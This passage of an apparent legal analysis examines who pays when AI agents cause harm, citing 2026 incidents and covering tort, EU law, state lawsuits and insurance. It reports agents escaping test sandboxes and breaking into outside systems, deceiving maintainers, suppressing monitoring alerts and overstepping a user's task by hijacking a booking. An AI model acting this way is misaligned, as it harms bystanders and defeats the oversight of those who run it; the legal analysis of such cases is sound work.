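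The second operator, a doctoral student planning 200 overnight runs with open internet access, would probably be negligent under the Hand formula. At AISI's rate, about 16 of those runs would include an unsanctioned action. If one in fifty of those caused a $10,000 loss, the expected loss would be about $3,300, and the student could avoid nearly all of it with an evening's work on the network settings. A supervisor who approved the plan might also be negligent, and would have less excuse because of their greater experience.

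The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, whom seldo cites, observed that OpenAI had identified itself and publicly described its decision to weaken the safeguards, and that it had plenty of money. By contrast, a bystander harmed by an agent run from a student flat may not be able to find the operator. Even a successful claim may be worth little, because the operator may have no savings and no insurance that covers the damage.

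## Liability without fault and action by public authorities

A bystander who cannot prove that anyone was careless may still have a claim under strict liability, which makes people pay for certain kinds of harm even if they were careful. Courts and legislators developed it for burst reservoirs, explosives and faulty goods. It does not fit the 2026 incidents well, because some of the models had never gone on sale and many of the victims were businesses.

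### Reservoirs, explosives and hacking tests

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner had a reservoir built over old shafts that, unknown to anyone involved, led to a neighbour's mine, and the water flooded it. The mill owner had to pay under a rule that anyone who keeps on their land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" is liable for the damage. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), by the business-law professor Deven Desai, suggests applying this rule to a company that loses control of software it meant to keep in a sandbox.

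A claim under English law would probably fail, because later cases confined the rule to exceptional dangers that escape from one piece of land and damage another. A firm that rents cloud machines has no interest in the land they stand on, and copying its files does not damage the land. OpenAI's models also stayed on its own servers and sent out commands. *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2026) sees a case for a broader rule, since claimants cannot look inside an AI model to prove what went wrong, but expects the courts to leave most incidents to negligence.

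American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. To decide which activities qualify, many use six factors from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law.

| Factor | For applying it to hacking tests | Against |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of harm to people, land or goods | The agents can break into systems, and the developer has switched off the misuse filters | Anthropic counted six break-ins in 141,006 runs |
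| The harm is likely to be great | An agent could reach a hospital or a utility | Most known losses were data and staff time |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | OpenAI's agents escaped through unknown flaws | A closed connection would have prevented Anthropic's incidents |
| The activity is not in common usage | Few organisations test unreleased models without filters | Many people run ordinary agents |
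| The place is unsuitable | The test machines could reach the public internet | A sealed laboratory is a suitable place |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Most tests can run offline | Tests reveal dangers before a model's release |

Because of the third factor, evidence that an incident was easy to prevent weakens a strict-liability claim, even though it strengthens a negligence claim. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), an appeals court refused to hold a shipper strictly liable for a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway car near Chicago, because careful handling could have prevented the leak. Anthropic could use the same argument about its open connection. OpenAI would find that argument harder to make, because its agents got through a barrier that it had built and repaired.

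The newer Restatement (Third) reduces the test to two conditions. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The second condition is easier for the claimant to meet if the model is unreleased, since, as The Conversation points out, most people have no access to such systems. The claim would be weaker against a student running a popular agent to organise files.

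A business can bring this kind of claim, but the harm has to be physical. Porcaro (2026) concedes in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that courts have traditionally looked for injuries and property damage, not stolen data or financial loss. As in negligence, the owner of a machine that an agent broke would therefore have a better claim than the owner of a database that the agent copied. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful.

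### Why an AI agent is not an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. Axios describes a case in Australia in which a man wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full. The AI agent he turned to allegedly broke into the gym's bookings and gave up somebody else's place to make room for him. If a human assistant had done that for an employer, the person who lost the place could probably have held the employer liable.

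Willison (2026), in *AI and Liability*, quotes Schneier and Nathan Sanders on a German ruling that made Google liable for errors in its AI-written search summaries. They argue that AI agents "are agents of the person or organization that deploys them" and that the law should treat them that way, because otherwise a company could escape responsibility by replacing its staff with software.

As with corporate crime, the obstacle in current law is that an AI system is not a person. It has no legal duties to breach, so it commits no wrong for which its operator could be vicariously liable. If courts did treat it as an employee, they would have to decide how carefully a reasonable AI agent behaves, and whether to compare it with a human professional or with other models.

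Treating AI agents as employees would help bystanders, because vicarious liability does not depend on whether the model is on sale or the victim is a consumer. But a legislature could get the same result by imposing strict liability directly, as the law does on the keeper of a tiger. Vicarious liability already covers human employees, so a laboratory must pay if its engineer carelessly leaves a network open.

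### Trespass to computers

Trespass to goods is wrongful interference with another person's belongings, including computers. The American version, trespass to chattels, requires intentional contact with the machine, but not carelessness or a wish to cause harm. An honest mistake about who owns the machine is no excuse. An operator who mistypes an address and tells an agent to take over the machine there could therefore be liable to its owner. The claim is weaker if the operator did not know the agent would leave its practice network.

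California also requires damage to the machine or to how it works, which is why Intel lost *Intel v. Hamidi*, by four votes to three. A former employee had sent six mailings over nearly two years to as many as 35,000 addresses, although Intel had asked him to stop and tried to block him. The damage seems sufficient in the case of the agent that deleted a user's account and continued until the application stopped responding. Quietly copying a database probably does not meet the test, although most owners would prefer an hour's outage to having their customers' messages copied.

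This year the High Court in England found Saudi Arabia liable for trespass to goods for infecting a critic's phones with spyware. UK Human Rights Blog notes that the infection was deliberate and that no reported case deals with unintentional entry into a database. It also mentions the separate claim of misuse of private information, which could suit people whose messages an agent copied. Neither claim depends on whether the model has been released. A business can sue for trespass to its equipment.

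### Product liability and the new EU directive

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even without proof that the manufacturers were careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

Suppose someone in a shared flat in Berlin runs a commercial agent released after that date, and it wipes a flatmate's family photographs. The flatmate can claim against the developer without having bought or used the agent, but must show that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The claim does not cover privacy losses from copied photographs, because the directive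 only compensates for data that is destroyed or corrupted. Free software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, so an agent program given away for free could be exempt even if the commercial model behind it is covered.

The directive gives little help to most victims of the 2026 tests. Only natural persons can claim, and they cannot recover for data used for professional purposes, so Hugging Face would get nothing. A developer also has a defence if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A claimant might argue that a company puts a model into service when it first uses the model commercially in the EU, even internally, but that argument would not cover a test on American servers.

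Britain's product law is narrower still. According to UK Human Rights Blog, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not cover software and protects only consumers, though the Law Commission is reviewing it. The European Commission proposed separate rules that would have made it easier for all victims of AI, including businesses, to prove their claims, but withdrew them in 2025.

American product liability mainly concerns products sold or distributed to others, and Ramakrishnan lists internal use among the situations it handles badly. Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT avoids this difficulty because ChatGPT is on the market. The suit includes claims for strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

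### Should AI testing carry strict liability?

The moral argument for strict liability is that the developer, unlike the bystander, chose the risk and hopes to profit from it. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI with blasting, where a person hit by rubble can expect compensation even if the blaster took reasonable precautions. Porcaro adds the practical argument that judges and juries would not have to study the latest research to decide what counts as reasonable care in an AI test.

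Strict liability also gives developers a reason to limit how many dangerous tests they run. Suppose that even with every reasonable precaution, one test in a million causes $250,000 of damage. The expected loss is 25 cents a test, or $2.5 million over ten million tests. Negligence law leaves that loss with bystanders, because the developer was careful. If the developer is strictly liable, it pays for the damage, so it gains by dropping tests that are worth less than 25 cents to it or by finding better precautions than a court would have demanded.

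Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, largely because it better accounts for benefits to other people. A safety test can protect millions who pay the developer nothing. If the developer has to pay for every accident but cannot charge for the protection, it may run too few tests.

Strict liability should not discourage tests that can run on a closed network, because a developer would pay only for harm to outsiders, and a test that stays contained causes none. It is more likely to discourage realistic tests that need some outside access. A government that wanted such a test could pay for it, which would be fairer than leaving the cost of any harm with whoever the agent attacked.

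Disclosure is the harder problem, because strict liability would strengthen the reason negligence law already gives developers not to investigate their own models. A developer that searched its old transcripts for intrusions could find some it would have to pay for, even if it had been careful. Strict liability does give developers less reason to hide how an accident happened, since admitting a careless mistake no longer decides the case, but it gives them more reason to hide that there was an accident at all. It therefore needs to be paired with a duty to search for and report accidents, with a penalty for concealment larger than the likely compensation.

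Members of Congress have proposed both fault-based liability and liability without fault. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. Weil, whom Stanciuc also quotes, disagrees that existing law is enough. He warns that it might leave nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

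### California's suit against OpenAI

A public authority can act even when the main victim does not want to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to sue, but Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) reports that he wants a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks.

California opened a formal investigation in August and on 29 September subpoenaed OpenAI for information. The Attorney General's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), described a wider inquiry into incidents involving OpenAI's models. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business in San Francisco.

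One claim in the California Attorney General's complaint is for public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a considerable number of people. The state does not have to show that a particular bystander lost money. The Attorney General argues that people who rely on internet-connected systems should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from unsafe experiments.

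Public nuisance still involves some fault, however. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld liability for paint makers that had promoted lead paint for homes despite knowing it was dangerous. That helps explain why the state stresses what OpenAI knew. The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had removed the safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had already escaped.

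The state also relies on incidents beyond Hugging Face. Stanciuc reports that the affected organisations listed in the complaint include the software registry RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and some of the agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. These allegations support a nuisance claim better than a single severe attack would, because they suggest a continuing danger to the public.

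The other claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. This claim does not require the model to have been on sale, but it depends heavily on what OpenAI promised. A developer that had said nothing about its testing would be harder to sue, so the law could discourage the public commitments that regulators want.

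California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, end the nuisance and give up profits from the conduct. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation, so the total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. The penalty would be a little over $200,000 if the court counted one for each of the more than 80 times OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents, or $2.5 billion if a million users were misled and it counted one for each user. Civil penalties go to public funds, so a bystander would still need a separate claim to recover its repair costs.

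OpenAI told the Associated Press that since the attack it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour, according to Boone. It also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general, but the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's improvements could persuade a judge that a court order is unnecessary, but they would not rebut the claim that its earlier assurances were false.

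### Other states

On 3 August, Iowa led 15 states in a letter to OpenAI. They asked the company to preserve its documents, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show it could run them responsibly (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). They said OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

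The letter could not force OpenAI to stop or to hand anything over. Three weeks later, Alabama, one of the 15, issued a subpoena. The state is investigating under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). These laws fit the incident poorly, because Hugging Face had no part in the test and was not a consumer whom OpenAI had deceived. Alabama would have a stronger case if it could show that OpenAI misled its own customers about safety.

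### Why California's incident law did not apply

California's AI law SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law did not oblige OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, because it covers only incidents that kill or injure somebody or cause catastrophic harm. The threshold for catastrophic harm is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

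The law's exclusion for tests is narrower than KQED suggests when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion is part of a further category of reportable incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and thereby shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It covers only deception during a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion might not have applied, though the state would still have had to show both the deception and the greater risk.

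A later disclosure may come closer to meeting the law's conditions. According to California, OpenAI reported in October that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone). If the agents did so by deception and outside a test, the remaining legal question would be how much the incident increased the risk of catastrophe.

Even when an incident must be reported, bystanders might not hear about it, because the report goes to the state. Data-breach laws require notice to the people affected, but generally from the company that held the data. If an agent copies a firm's customer records, the firm may have to write to every customer at its own expense, while the agent's operator has no equivalent duty to them.

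In October, after the false police tip came to light, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm. It warned that late notice and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," Stanciuc reports.

### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

Under Article 2(8), the EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of an AI system or model before its release. A developer can argue that legislators meant to exempt hacking tests on unreleased models, because they wanted companies to be able to experiment without first meeting the rules for finished products, and an accident during an experiment does not turn the model into a finished product.

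The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on more than one model, and at least one, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public. OpenAI would find the exemption much harder to claim for that model. A company could reply that it was testing a new configuration without the usual filters, but the Act refers to activity before a model reaches the market, not to every later experiment on it.

The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce possible risks from a model's development as well as its use. Regulators could argue that this duty would mean little if the exemption covered everything before release. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act supports this argument, since under it developers should manage risks throughout a model's life and report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, generally within five days. But a voluntary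 code cannot override an exemption in the Act.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which means testing outside a laboratory or simulation. Anthropic's browsing exercise on live websites looks like such a test. OpenAI's exercise does not, because the company meant to keep its agents contained. On that reading, a developer that deliberately lets an agent onto the internet has more duties than one whose containment fails, even though the containment failure may do more harm. If the Act applies, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but none of that money would go to the bystander.

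### When the tester is a government

AISI is part of a British government department, so a bystander harmed by one of its tests would have to sue the state. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 allows this by making the government liable for its employees' wrongs in much the same way as a private employer. An American software maintainer could also sue in England, though the court would normally apply the law of the place where the damage occurred. The maintainers whom AISI's agent deceived would still have trouble recovering much, because their main loss was time.

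Suing AISI in the United States would be harder, because American law gives foreign governments immunity unless an exception applies. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a man in Maryland said that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware and recorded his activity. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because the exception for civil wrongs requires the whole wrong to occur in the United States, and Ethiopia had acted partly from abroad. AISI could make the same argument about a test its staff planned in Britain. A claimant might do better under the exception for commercial activity, since private contractors also run such tests, but AISI would reply that it was assessing dangers for the government, not trading.

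English courts have been more open to such claims. Before the spyware judgment against Saudi Arabia, the High Court had ruled that the kingdom was not immune, because the case involved personal injury suffered in Britain. That exception to immunity also covers damage to tangible property, but it probably would not cover a British firm if a foreign government's agent had only copied its data.

In the United States, the federal government can be sued for negligence, but not for many policy decisions. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), which concerned damage from a military aircraft's sonic boom, the Supreme Court held that the statute allowing such suits does not permit strict liability for dangerous activities. If courts imposed strict liability for AI testing, a private laboratory would have to pay for an accident it caused without negligence, but a federal agency would not. A legislature that adopted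 strict liability should explicitly apply it to government testers.

Liability might not change a government tester's behaviour much. Weil (2024), in *The Limits of Liability*, argues that officials respond more to political incentives than to economic ones. AISI's conduct after July is consistent with that, since it paused its riskiest tests and tightened its internet controls without a court order. Those changes protect third parties from future harm but do not compensate anyone already harmed.

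### What insurance covers

If an agent breaks into a company's systems, the company may be able to claim on its own cyber insurance. These policies commonly pay for investigators, data recovery and lost income after unauthorised access, whether the intruder is a person or a program. The insurer can then sue the operator in the victim's place. Insurers have the money and lawyers to do this, so an insurer may well bring the first important case.

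Some cyber policies exclude attacks by governments. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required insurers in its market to exclude certain losses from state-backed attacks. An accidental intrusion by AISI would not naturally be described as a state-backed attack, and the standard exclusions generally apply only when an operation seriously damages a country's ability to function. But not every policy uses the standard wording, so a victim would need to check how its own policy defines such an attack.

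An operator's ordinary business liability policy is less likely to help. It covers injury and damage to tangible property, and the standard American form excludes the loss or corruption of electronic data. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that also exclude harm arising from generative AI. The clauses' definition of generative AI includes models that produce text or code, so they could remove cover even when an agent's commands damage factory equipment. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which would apply to almost any use of AI.

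These exclusions are not universal, and some insurers sell cover specifically for AI failures. A cyber policy may also cover claims against the operator, but typically only those caused by a failure of the operator's own security. That could include an agent's escape from a sandbox, but it is less clear that it would include an agent's use of an internet connection the operator had deliberately opened. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, describes insurers as entering "uncharted territory", because models fail in unpredictable ways that make foreseeability and causation difficult to judge.

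Students and hobbyists have even less protection. Home insurance often includes personal liability cover, but usually only for bodily injury and damage to physical property. If an agent wiped a neighbour's storage drive without harming the hardware, the insurer could refuse to pay, and the student who ran the agent would owe any compensation personally.
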